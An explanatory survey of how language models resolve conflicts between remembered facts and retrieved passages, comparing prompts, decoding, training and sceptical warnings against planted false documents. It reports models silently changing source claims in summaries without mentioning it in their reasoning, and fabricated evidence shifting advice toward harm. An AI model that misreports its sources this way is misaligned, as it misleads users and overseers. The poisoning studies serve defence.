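*ClashEval* (2024) measures how models choose when exactly one of the two sources is right, which covers the two middle rows of the table of four cases. The last column below averages the first and third, so it is equivalent to the disturbance adaptation rate. All figures are percentages.

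| Model | Only memory right: kept memory | Only memory right: followed passage | Only passage right: followed passage | Average of right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 | 74.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 53.9 |

These 2024 models accepted corrections at similar rates and differed mainly in how often they followed wrong passages. GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer for a wrong passage about twice as often as Claude Opus, but was no more likely to accept a correct passage. A model that always followed the passage would average 50, and GPT-3.5 did hardly better. Still, every model followed correct passages more often than wrong ones, so a model's decision to follow a passage was some evidence that the passage was correct.

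How well a model knows a fact probably helps predict whether it will follow a false passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that this influence depends on the set-up. When a false statement simply precedes the question, nothing prompts the model to compare it with memory. When the model has already stated its own answer, the false statement competes with that answer, and the model should be more likely to keep to its answer if it knows the fact well.

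To test this, Jeripity Venkata sorted 450 PopQA questions into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Five models received a one-sentence false statement, either with the question or in a later turn, after they had answered it. The table gives the percentage of cases where each model adopted the false answer, for the most-viewed and least-viewed groups only.

| Model | Statement alone, least-known subjects | Statement alone, best-known subjects | After own answer, least-known subjects | After own answer, best-known subjects |
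|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

Four of the five models adopted the lone statement almost every time, however well known the subject was. After committing to an answer, all except Gemini were clearly less likely to change it when the subject was famous. (The paper's safety discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results give that rate for the least-known facts.) DeepSeek's rates are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of these cases.

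The near-total acceptance of a lone statement is less alarming than it looks, because the prompt contains only a sentence and a question it answers, which a reader could easily take for a comprehension exercise. The models also didn't always know the right answer, and even GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% of the questions unaided. But missing knowledge does not fully explain the result. GPT-5.5 adopted the falsehood on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly in a version of the test that included its earlier answer in the prompt. Llama did so on 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83.0% of those it had answered incorrectly, which suggests that its right answers were more firmly stored than its wrong ones.

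These results come from one researcher's preprint, and the questions are mostly about films, books and other creative works. Other evidence mostly agrees that models keep to memory more on well-known subjects. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, it kept to memory in about 80% of cases on the most popular subjects. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models kept to memory more for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3 32B showed no such trend. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their measure of frequency may not match the training data. Capitals are also easy facts, so a model may have learned the capital of even the least-mentioned country better than facts about an obscure film director.

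Whether a fact changes over time may matter more than how well known it is. Augenstein describes tests on DynamicQA, a dataset of static, temporal and disputable facts, in which manipulated passages shifted models' answers most on static facts. Users would want the opposite, since only memories of changing facts go stale. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect on PopQA, using the number of edits to a subject's entry in the Wikidata database as a measure of change, and found none. That is weak evidence against the DynamicQA result, since PopQA contains mostly stable facts and the edit counts include changes unrelated to the question.

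### Relevance and credibility

Augenstein's summary of the work on DRUID, the dataset of real evidence about fact-checked claims, suggests that models respond much more to a text's topic than to its source, whereas a careful human reader considers both. Models made more use of evidence that closely resembled the claim, while references to external sources had little correlation with use. Pages from fact-checkers strongly influenced the models, but Augenstein thinks this is probably because they are direct and assertive, and anyone can write a false page in that style.

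A retriever also selects passages for their resemblance to the question, so the resemblance that gets a false passage into the prompt may then increase its influence. But the DRUID findings are correlations across natural texts. To separate the effects of relevance and credibility properly, an experimenter would have to change only a passage's stated source.

An irrelevant passage can also keep a model from giving an answer it remembers. Xie and colleagues asked models questions whose answers the models had firmly in memory, and added a single irrelevant passage to each question. ChatGPT replied that it was uncertain in 72.0% of cases, and Llama 2 7B gave an irrelevant answer in 92.4%. Both gave the remembered answer less than 10% of the time.

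### Several passages at once

A search usually returns more than one passage, and a second passage can reduce the effect of a false one. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4's memorization ratio rose from 8.9% when both passages opposed its memory to 65.4% when one supported it and one opposed it. ChatGPT's ratio rose from 3.7% to 43.0%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with the model's memory. The bias helps when the memory is right but makes errors harder to correct when the memory is wrong.

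The number of passages on each side also mattered. With two opposing passages and one supporting one, the ratio fell to 50.3% for GPT-4 and 30.0% for ChatGPT. The order of the passages made little difference to GPT-4 but a large difference to some other models. Llama 2 7B kept to memory in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came last, so the way passages happened to be ranked could decide the answer.

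### Evidence that is hard to falsify

Most of these tests use a false passage that contradicts a simple fact. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied fabricated evidence that a model can't easily refute. Their dataset, MisBelief, contains 4,800 false claims adapted from news articles, each with supporting evidence. They asked seven models, including GPT-5, to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without the evidence.

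The models gave the claims low ratings when they saw them alone, and adding the evidence raised the ratings by 93.0% on average. That percentage exaggerates the change because the scale starts at 1, so a move from 1 to 2 counts as a doubling. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 to 3.91, about half the length of the scale, and moved from disbelief to belief. Cruder fabricated evidence lowered GPT-5's average to 1.72. How much the evidence misled the model therefore depended on its quality, as it did with the swapped and coherent passages in the earlier studies.

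The evidence changed GPT-5's advice as well as its ratings. On 800 requests for advice, it changed 29% of the model's suggestions, often from cautious to potentially harmful. GPT-5 resisted better on some subjects than on others. With the evidence, its average rating for the subtlest claims was 3.21 in health and 4.08 in sports.

A rise in these ratings can be reasonable. Human experts found 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and someone who sees only convincing evidence for an unfamiliar claim has some reason to believe it. Wan and colleagues conclude that larger models can be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5 72B gave higher ratings than Qwen2.5 32B. But the larger model already gave higher ratings without any evidence, and on the subtlest claims the evidence raised its average by only 1.29 points, compared with 1.79 for the smaller model.

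Their comparison of one model with and without step-by-step reasoning is more persuasive. When Qwen-turbo saw the subtlest claims alone, it rated them about the same in both modes, averaging 2.03 with reasoning and 2.09 without. When it also saw the evidence, the averages were 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning builds on whatever premises the model receives and favours consistency with them over checking them against memory. Sun and colleagues similarly found that asking models for a rationale made them rely more on the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues included reasoning versions of Ministral 3 but allowed each reply only ten tokens, too few for any reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning has this effect.

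The problem affects large models too, although the tests of them are less detailed. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each appear in only one of these studies. Fouilhé and colleagues ran the controls for length, repetition and wording on open models of at most 32 billion parameters, because they needed access to each model's probabilities.

### What a defence must handle

The hardest case for a defence is a fluent passage that makes a plausible false claim about something obscure. A filter for clumsy text or absurd claims would mostly catch passages that models already tend not to follow. Checking the passage against the model's memory is more promising for famous facts, but people often retrieve passages because the model doesn't know the answer. For those questions, a defence needs evidence from elsewhere, such as other passages or the source's track record. Counting the passages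 that agree is not enough, because a false claim copied onto two pages would outnumber a single accurate page.

A defence against misleading passages must also let the model accept correct ones. The models in *ClashEval* accepted between 84% and 90% of correct passages when their memory was wrong, so a method that makes a model less likely to follow any passage could prevent many of these corrections.

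A small change in wording can reverse a model's preference, so a defence that works with one prompt may fail with another, and its designers need to test it with several. They also need to test the advice the model gives, because a model can rate a passage as less credible and still pass on its harmful suggestion.

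## Context-faithful prompts

A small change in wording can determine whether a model answers from its memory or from a passage. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues looked for wordings that lead a model to answer from the passage, and for worked examples that have the same effect when placed before the question. Neither technique changes the model's weights, so both work on models available only as an online service.

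Most of their experiments used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model with 175 billion parameters, and they repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but later researchers still use the prompts as a baseline.

### The wording of the prompts

The base prompt gives the passage and then the question, and the other prompts add a few words to it. The table shows each template filled in with shortened versions of the question and the Super Bowl passage in which "Bosco" replaces Lady Gaga. Every prompt ends with "A:", and the model writes its answer after that. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt also lists the options.

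| Prompt | Template | Filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Base | {passage} Q: {question}? | The show was headlined by Bosco. Q: who performed the halftime show? |
| Attributed | {passage} Q: {question} based on the given text? | The show was headlined by Bosco. Q: who performed the halftime show based on the given text? |
| Instruction-based | Instruction: {instruction} {passage} Q: {question}? | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. The show was headlined by Bosco. Q: who performed the halftime show? |
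| Opinion-based | Bob said, "{passage}" Q: {question} in Bob's opinion? | Bob said, "The show was headlined by Bosco." Q: who performed the halftime show in Bob's opinion? |
| Opinion plus instruction | Instruction: {instruction} Bob said, "{passage}" Q: {question} in Bob's opinion? | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. Bob said, "The show was headlined by Bosco." Q: who performed the halftime show in Bob's opinion? |

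Zhou and colleagues used automatic prompt engineering (APE) to generate the instructions. In APE, a language model receives a few inputs with the desired outputs and proposes instructions that might produce them. APE then keeps the instruction that scores best on a separate set of questions. The narrator is always called Bob, though Zhou and colleagues note that another name would work.

With the full passage, text-davinci-003 returned "Lady Gaga" for the base, attributed and instruction-based prompts, and "Bosco" for the opinion-based and combined prompts.

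### Why asking for an opinion might help

Zhou and colleagues explain the opinion-based prompt by analogy with how people answer questions. A factual question usually has one correct answer, so a person who remembers it doesn't need to look at the text. Opinions differ from person to person, so answering a question about Bob's opinion requires paying attention to what Bob said. Zhou and colleagues expect the same wording to help with abstention, because a narrator's statement often doesn't reveal his opinion on other matters.

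This explanation motivated the prompt, but the paper reports no experiment that tests it. The scores show that the prompt works, but not that it works by drawing more attention to the passage. A simpler explanation is that the prompt changes the question. If Bob said that Bosco headlined the show, then "Bosco" is the correct answer to who performed in Bob's opinion, and the model's memory of Lady Gaga doesn't contradict it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by attributing the passage to Bob but asking the plain question, or by asking for Bob's opinion without quoting him.

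Someone who asks a search assistant who performed at halftime doesn't see the template that the software adds to the question. If the template changes the question to one about Bob's opinion and the software displays the reply as a plain answer, the user will mistake a report of what the passage claims for a statement of fact.

### Counterfactual demonstrations

A demonstration is a solved example that comes before the real question, and models often learn from a few of them what kind of answer is expected. In a counterfactual demonstration, the passage contains a false answer and the solution repeats it. For the halftime question, a demonstration might be a passage about another concert with the singer's name replaced by a different one, a question about who sang, and the replacement name as the answer.

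Zhou and colleagues choose the demonstrations separately for each question. RoBERTa, a language model that others had further trained to compare the meanings of sentences, turns the test item and every available counterfactual example into vectors. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The most similar examples go into the prompt, up to 16 or as many as fit. As a control, Zhou and colleagues also tried factual demonstrations, in which the passage and the answer are both true.

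### Results when the passage is false

The main test replaced the correct answer in each Natural Questions passage with another name. It included only questions that the model answered correctly without the passage. The table gives the memorization ratio M_R, the percentage of original answers among replies that gave either the original or the substituted answer.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, no demonstrations | GPT-3.5, factual | GPT-3.5, counterfactual | Llama 2, no demonstrations | Llama 2, factual | Llama 2, counterfactual |
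|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 8.4 |
| Attributed | 16.6 | 41.0 | 4.9 | 26.4 | 35.9 | 7.6 |
| Instruction-based | 17.7 | 40.8 | 6.8 | 20.2 | 37.5 | 7.3 |
| Opinion-based | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 32.4 | 6.7 |
| Opinion plus instruction | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 | 15.1 | 27.5 | 5.2 |

Without demonstrations, the combined prompt reduced GPT-3.5's ratio from 35.2% to 9.1%. Just adding "based on the given text" to the question achieved most of that reduction, lowering the ratio to 16.6%. Counterfactual demonstrations had a larger effect than any change in wording. They lowered the ratio to 7.0% with the base prompt, and switching to the combined prompt lowered it only a little further, to 3.0%.

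Factual demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's ratio to 53.3% with the base prompt. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the questions come from Wikipedia, so a model can answer many of them without reading the passage. A factual demonstration doesn't show whether its answer came from the passage or from memory. The share of GPT-3.5's replies that consisted of the substituted answer alone rose from 6.2% to 35.1%, so it seems to have learned from the demonstrations to answer briefly, but not which source to use. The same demonstrations didn't harm every model, since Llama 2's ratio fell slightly.

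The same swapping procedure produced the counterfactual demonstrations and the test passages. A model might therefore have learned to pick out a name that doesn't fit its surroundings, which is a narrower skill than following a passage. Zhou and colleagues did not test the demonstrations on coherent false passages, where no name stands out.

Prompts had less effect in relation extraction. The combined prompt reduced GPT-3.5's memorization ratio from 22.5% to 15.9%, while the attributed prompt raised it slightly, to 24.6%. Llama 2's ratio fell from 81.6% to only 72.8% with the combined prompt, but to 16.2% with the base prompt and counterfactual demonstrations. Llama 2 was still poor at the task, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, that never exceeded 41.7. A model with a low memorization ratio rarely gives its old answer, but it may still be bad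 at extracting the new one.

### Results when the passage has no answer

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the prompts help a model abstain when the passage doesn't answer the question. They took multiple-choice questions from RealTime QA, a set of news questions from June 2022 onwards, along with documents returned by a search. They added "I don't know" to the options and made it the right answer when the documents didn't contain the answer. In one example, the question is from which African country the runner Mo Farah was trafficked to Britain, but the retrieved text is a short biography of a gas policy campaigner.

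On the questions with unhelpful documents, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the base prompt and 87.8% with the combined one. Adding "based on the given text" alone raised the rate to 65.3%. These figures are less precise than they look because only 50 of the test's 113 questions are unanswerable. The improvement from 30.6% to 87.8% amounts to fewer than 30 questions, and a difference of a few points between two prompts may come from a single question.

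The instruction-based prompt reached a surprising 81.6%. APE had chosen the instruction "answer a question based on the provided input-output pairs", but without demonstrations the prompt contained no such pairs. So either the words "based on the provided" were enough, or the model responded more to the presence of an instruction than to its meaning.

GPT-3.5 answered all the answerable questions correctly with every prompt, so abstaining more often did not lower its accuracy on them. With three demonstrations, the combined prompt raised Llama 2's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 69.4% to 91.8% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 56.5% to 43.5%. Its overall accuracy rose by less than three points, to 64.9%. The prompt mostly made Llama 2 say "I don't know" more often, whether or not the passage contained the answer.

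### Model size and true passages

Zhou and colleagues ran the prompts without demonstrations on four OpenAI models, with 0.3, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The combined prompt gave the lowest memorization ratio at every size. Larger models generally had lower ratios on the questions they could answer closed-book, but higher ratios on the full set because they had memorized more answers. The closed-book comparison is also uneven, since the smallest model could answer only 121 of the questions and the largest 2,773. Small models have probably memorized mostly very well-known facts, so they may have been tested on the answers that are hardest for a passage to override.

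Model size mattered more for abstention. With small models, the opinion-based prompt did no better than the base prompt and sometimes did worse. Zhou and colleagues suspect that small models have poor reading comprehension, which leads to low confidence, and that the prompt turns their correct but low-confidence answers into "I don't know".

They also tested whether the prompts reduce accuracy when the passage is true, by giving GPT-3.5 the same questions with the original passages. Without demonstrations, 92.1% of replies contained the right answer with the base prompt, 91.3% with the opinion-based prompt and 90.5% with the combined one. With counterfactual demonstrations, the figures were 93.6%, 92.8% and 92.7%, so seeing false examples did not lead the model to give false answers to true passages.

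But in this check the model already knew every answer, so its memory and the passage both gave the right one. The check does not cover the Twitter case, where the model's memory is wrong and a true passage corrects it, which is the case the method was designed for. The nearest evidence comes from the answerable news questions, which concern events after GPT-3.5's training data ended. GPT-3.5 answered all of them correctly with the base prompt, so the better prompts could not improve on it. Zhou and colleagues therefore showed that their prompts make a model adopt new answers, but nearly all of those answers were false.

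### The same results with truth as the standard

In the Natural Questions test, the passage always contradicts a correct answer that the model has memorized, so a lower memorization ratio means that the passage misled the model more often. With the base prompt, 59.0% of GPT-3.5's replies contained the false answer. The combined prompt raised this to 79.1%, and adding counterfactual demonstrations raised it to 90.9%. The share of replies that contained the right answer fell from 32.1% to 7.9% and then to 2.8%. If the same replies were scored for resistance to misinformation, the base prompt without demonstrations would rank above all the context-faithful prompts.

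Zhou and colleagues describe their work as "assuming the reliability of the provided context". The method is sound under that assumption, but using the prompts on text that nobody has checked, such as web search results, is risky.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured this risk on newer models. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two passages for each of 3,629 questions about dated news events, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a planted false answer. The Baseline prompt lets the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and tells it to resolve conflicts in favour of the answer it judges correct. The Verify prompt gives the passage priority and tells the model to check whether the passage is reliable, then answer from it or abstain. The table gives percentages for the 1,827 events that happened before the models' training data ended.

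| Model | False answers adopted, Baseline | False answers adopted, Verify | Right with true passage, Baseline | Right with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |

Every model adopted more false answers when the passage had priority. The two models that resisted best, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, lost most of their advantage. For example, when asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini answered correctly both without a passage and with a false passage under Baseline, but under Verify it gave the name planted in the passage, Julian Castro. The increase was largest where the model knew the answer. On the 1,139 questions that o4-mini answered correctly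 without a passage, adoption of the false answer rose by 60.4 percentage points, compared with 41.1 points on the rest.

Verify lowered accuracy with true passages for a different reason. The models often abstained even though the passage contained the answer, and abstentions accounted for 97.5% of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost. This loss comes from the checking and the permission to abstain, so a pure context-faithful prompt might avoid it.

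Lai and Huang separated the effects of the priority rule and the check on 902 questions about events too recent for the models to know. With a prompt that gave the passage priority but didn't ask for a check, models adopted false answers more often than under Baseline. Adding the check lowered the rate again in all five models tested. The priority rule alone therefore makes a false passage more harmful. Because the models know few of these recent answers, the comparison is weak evidence of how often the rule overrides a correct memory.

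Recent events are also where following the passage should help most. Across all 1,802 of them, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions unaided. With a true passage and the Baseline prompt, they answered correctly 71.6% to 86.9% of the time, and Verify lowered this figure for all six models. When a model has no answer of its own, it mostly follows the passage even without an instruction to do so.

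### Retests on newer models

Bi and colleagues tested Zhou's prompts on three models from 2023 and 2024 as baselines for their own method. On Natural Questions with swapped names, the combined prompt reduced the memorization ratio from 53.4% to 22.9% for Llama 3 8B, from 51.0% to 18.8% for Mistral 7B and from 50.7% to 22.7% for Qwen2 7B. These reductions are sizeable, but the resulting ratios are higher than the 9.1% and 15.1% that Zhou and colleagues reported on Natural Questions for the same prompt without demonstrations.

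Many of these newer models' replies contained both answers. With the base prompt, 60.7% of Llama 3's replies included the false answer and 69.5% included the original, so at least 30% included both. With the combined prompt, at least 13% included both. The score counts every mention of the original answer as a failure to follow the passage. But a reply that names both answers may be the most useful to a user who wants the truth, since it shows that the sources disagree.

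A prompt developed on one model can make another model less likely to give the passage's answer. On ConFiQA, a benchmark of counterfactual passages built by the same researchers who ran the test, the combined prompt worked for two of the three models. On questions that need a single fact, it raised the share of replies with the passage's answer from 39.3% to 60.3% for Mistral and from 24.0% to 58.0% for Qwen2, but lowered it from 35.8% to 32.7% for Llama 3. When every link in a chain of facts was false, Llama 3's share fell from 21.7% to 13.0%.

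For simple questions, the largest recent models hardly need special wording. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, a 2026 study of reasoning under knowledge conflict, tested eight model configurations, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without visible reasoning. When told to use only the supplied document, they followed it in 95.0% to 99.0% of cases and never kept their own answer when the document contradicted it. An opinion-based prompt could add at most a few percentage points.

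In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) found that GPT-4o abstained more often with plain instructions than with the opinion-based prompt. They built a benchmark from 331 questions and answers about government policy in Singapore, on subjects such as visas, pensions, health insurance and driving. For each question, they removed the entry that answered it and gave GPT-4o either all the remaining entries or the five most similar, so the right response was always to abstain. The table gives the percentage of questions on which GPT-4o abstained.

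| System prompt | All remaining entries | Five most similar entries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: cite sources and say when nothing relevant is found | 26.6 | 40.2 |
| Opinion-based: treat the context as a narrator's statement | 32.0 | 38.4 |
| Conservative: rely strictly on the context and abstain if it lacks the answer | 49.2 | 60.7 |

The opinion-based prompt did not clearly improve on the basic one. Zhou and colleagues found otherwise on GPT-3.5, but their set-up also differed in many ways. Their test offered "I don't know" as an option, whereas GPT-4o had to write it unprompted, and their base prompt, unlike the one here, didn't mention missing information. Even with the conservative prompt and the five closest entries, GPT-4o answered about 39% of the questions, and two thirds of those answers were mostly incorrect. The conservative prompt may also make the model abstain more often when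 the answer is present, but Foo and colleagues didn't measure this.

Summaries may be harder to keep faithful than short answers. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests models on documents that differ only in whether the main claim is true. When the claim conflicted with a model's beliefs, models with safety and instruction training sometimes changed it without saying so. The changes ranged from adding a hedge to reporting the opposite of what the source said. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the summary made this worse, and GPT-4o's reasoning never mentioned the change. An analyst who needs an accurate record of a false document therefore can't rely on a model's general tendency to follow text.

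### What developers advise

Developer guidance has settled on simple, conservative restrictions. Foo and colleagues cite *Reduce hallucinations*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, for the view that when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, a model should not use knowledge from its training and should abstain if its context is insufficient. This suits a chatbot that answers from a government department's own rules, because the department wrote them and can correct them. Using the same instruction with open web results carries the risk that Lai and Huang measured.

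An instruction to use only the supplied documents also does not address whether those documents are true. It stops the model from filling gaps with facts it recalls poorly, which is what Foo and colleagues tested, but it requires the model to disregard knowledge that might have exposed a false passage.

### Favouring the passage during decoding

Context-aware decoding seeks the same result without changing the prompt. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compute the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the passage c and once without it. They then favour tokens that the passage has made more likely. For a question x and a next token y, the adjusted probability is

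p_adj(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

where both probabilities also depend on the words the model has already written. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. At α = 0 decoding is normal, and for knowledge conflicts Shi and colleagues used α = 1.

In their example, a passage states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the language model LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two. Suppose that without the passage the model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "three" 0.1, and that the passage changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, so "two" is still more likely. With α = 1, the scores become 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 for "two" and 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 for "three". Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives "three" a probability of 0.8.

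The formula works the same way for a false passage, and it can favour an implausible claim even more. Suppose the passage gives the answer as "five", and the model assigns "five" a probability of 0.01 without the passage and 0.3 with it, while "two" goes from 0.9 to 0.7. The adjusted probability of "five" is then about 0.94. The formula divides by the claim's probability without the passage, so the lower that probability is, the larger the boost.

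On Natural Questions with swapped names, the method raised the share of LLaMA 30B's answers that exactly matched the substituted name from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original passages, exact matches with the right answer also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, because this early model often failed to use the passage it was given. FLAN-T5 11B, which was trained to follow instructions, already used passages well, and it gained 4.1 points on the swapped passages and lost 3.0 on the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on Natural Questions.

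The method requires the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't suit services that return only text. It also runs the model twice for each token, which doubles the computation (*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, 2025).

### Training models to follow the passage

Training can make the preference for the passage part of the model. Context-DPO, the method of Bi and colleagues, uses pairs of replies to the same counterfactual passage and question. The faithful reply y_w reasons from the false facts in the passage, and the stubborn reply y_l reasons from the true ones. Training uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises the average of

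−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the passage with the question, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the faithful reply's probability under π, divided by its probability under π₀, grows compared with the same ratio for the stubborn reply. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the original.

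On the single-fact questions in ConFiQA, this reduced the memorization ratio from 55.3% to 15.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 65.4% to 13.5% for Qwen2 7B, without any special prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful replies alone hardly helped, leaving Llama 3 at 53.3%. The comparison with stubborn replies seems to teach the model to prefer the passage over its memory.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CANOE, a method that uses reinforcement learning on 10,000 synthetic questions. Some have simple contexts, some require several steps of reasoning, some mix in irrelevant passages and some are counterfactual. The model writes several replies to each question, each with a long answer and a short one, and training favours replies that earn more reward than the others in the group. Replies earn reward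 for a short answer that matches the context and for using the required format. They also earn reward if the model can still work out the right short answer when the long answer replaces the original context.

Si and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B trained with CANOE averaged 73.6% over eleven datasets, compared with 65.3% for GPT-4o. The lead depends heavily on tests that count the false answer as correct. On the counterfactual part of FaithEval, the CANOE model scored 74.6% and GPT-4o 47.5%, although GPT-4o could answer 96.3% of those questions correctly from its training. GPT-4o scored higher, 57.8% to 51.7%, on four open-domain question sets with real retrieved passages, where the true answer counts as correct. CANOE still raised Llama 3's score on those sets from 44.8% to 51.7%, so training a model to use its context also helped somewhat in ordinary retrieval.

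Both groups checked whether training had damaged the models' factual knowledge and found little change, but they asked the test questions without a passage. A model can retain its knowledge and still follow any passage that contradicts that knowledge, which is the behavior the counterfactual training examples reward. Bi and colleagues recommend this kind of training as standard practice for language models. A developer can delete a context-faithful prompt, but a user of a model trained this way would have to find a prompt strong enough to override the training.

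## Prompts that tell the model to doubt the passage or to abstain

An instruction to answer only from the passage gives a model no reason to reject a false one. A developer can instead write a sceptical prompt, which warns the model that the passage may be false, or add a rule that lets the model abstain. Both are as easy to implement as a context-faithful prompt, but the warning addresses passages that are wrong, while most abstention rules address passages that lack the answer.

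### Warnings about false passages

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues tested a warning on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each multiple-choice question came with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. One question asks which U.S. state was first. The right answer is Delaware, but the paragraph argues for Virginia because English settlers founded Jamestown there in 1607. The score, called the misinformation susceptibility rate, covers only questions that the model answers correctly without a passage.

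Before adding the warning, they varied where the paragraph appeared. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as coming from the user or the assistant, which is the model itself. All six models accepted the false answer more often when the paragraph had its own user turn than when it shared one with the question. On items from Natural Questions, giving the paragraph its own turn raised the rate from 48.1% to 55.6% for GPT-4o and from 54.6% to 84.3% for Mistral 7B. When the same paragraph appeared as an assistant turn, GPT-4o's rate was 27.6%.

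Han and colleagues attribute the influence of the user's turn to instruction-tuning. Before this training, all four open models accepted the most falsehoods from the assistant's turn. Afterwards, three of them accepted the most from a separate user turn. The comparison is rough because untuned models have no conversation format, so the experimenters had to label the turns themselves. Still, software that puts retrieved text in a separate user turn may give that text more influence than its developer intended.

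The warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, told the model to rely on its own knowledge if the document appeared to contain incorrect information. On Natural Questions, this lowered the average rate over the three positions by 69.1% for GPT-4o and 20.1% for GPT-4o mini. The paper reports these reductions in percentage points, but they must be relative changes because GPT-4o's average was only about 44% without the warning. With the warning, the average was therefore roughly 14% for GPT-4o and roughly 60% for GPT-4o mini.

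The warning hardly changed the rates of the four open models. Han and colleagues suspect that commercial models follow system prompts more strictly. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also answered more of the questions correctly from memory, and the study included no large open model, so it can't show whether the difference comes from stricter prompt-following, greater knowledge, or model size.

An earlier warning did little for GPT-3.5. Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, added one false document to a copy of Wikipedia for each of 1,500 questions. GPT-3.5 then read the ten passages that best matched each question, with a caution that a minor portion of them "may be designed to mislead you". The effect depended on how the false documents had been made:

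| False document | Accuracy without warning | Accuracy with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch to support a false answer | 30.1% | 32.5% |
| Real article edited to support a false answer | 27.3% | 25.5% |
| False answer restated in ten ways | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Without any false documents, accuracy was 37.1%. The two changes were about 37 questions gained and 28 lost, so the warning didn't consistently help. It also didn't tell the model what to do about a suspect passage, whereas the later warning told it to rely on its own knowledge.

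### A prompt with an option to reject the passage

In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave models a more specific way to express doubt. Their neutral prompt offers three options: the right answer, one wrong answer and "I don't know". The sceptical prompt adds two more, each pairing a statement that the context is incorrect with one of the two answers. A third prompt, called faithful, tells the model to trust the context over its own judgement. For each question, a language model wrote one passage supporting the wrong answer and another supporting the right one.

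The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions items each model answered correctly, rounded to whole numbers. The scores seem to be based on about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Model | No passage | False passage, neutral | False passage, sceptical | False passage, faithful | True passage, neutral | True passage, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 48 | 37 | 33 | 98 | 99 |
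| GPT-4 | 92 | 33 | 79 | 5 | 98 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 58 | 86 | 25 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80 | 35 | 44 | 28 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90 | 49 | 65 | 21 | 98 | 98 |
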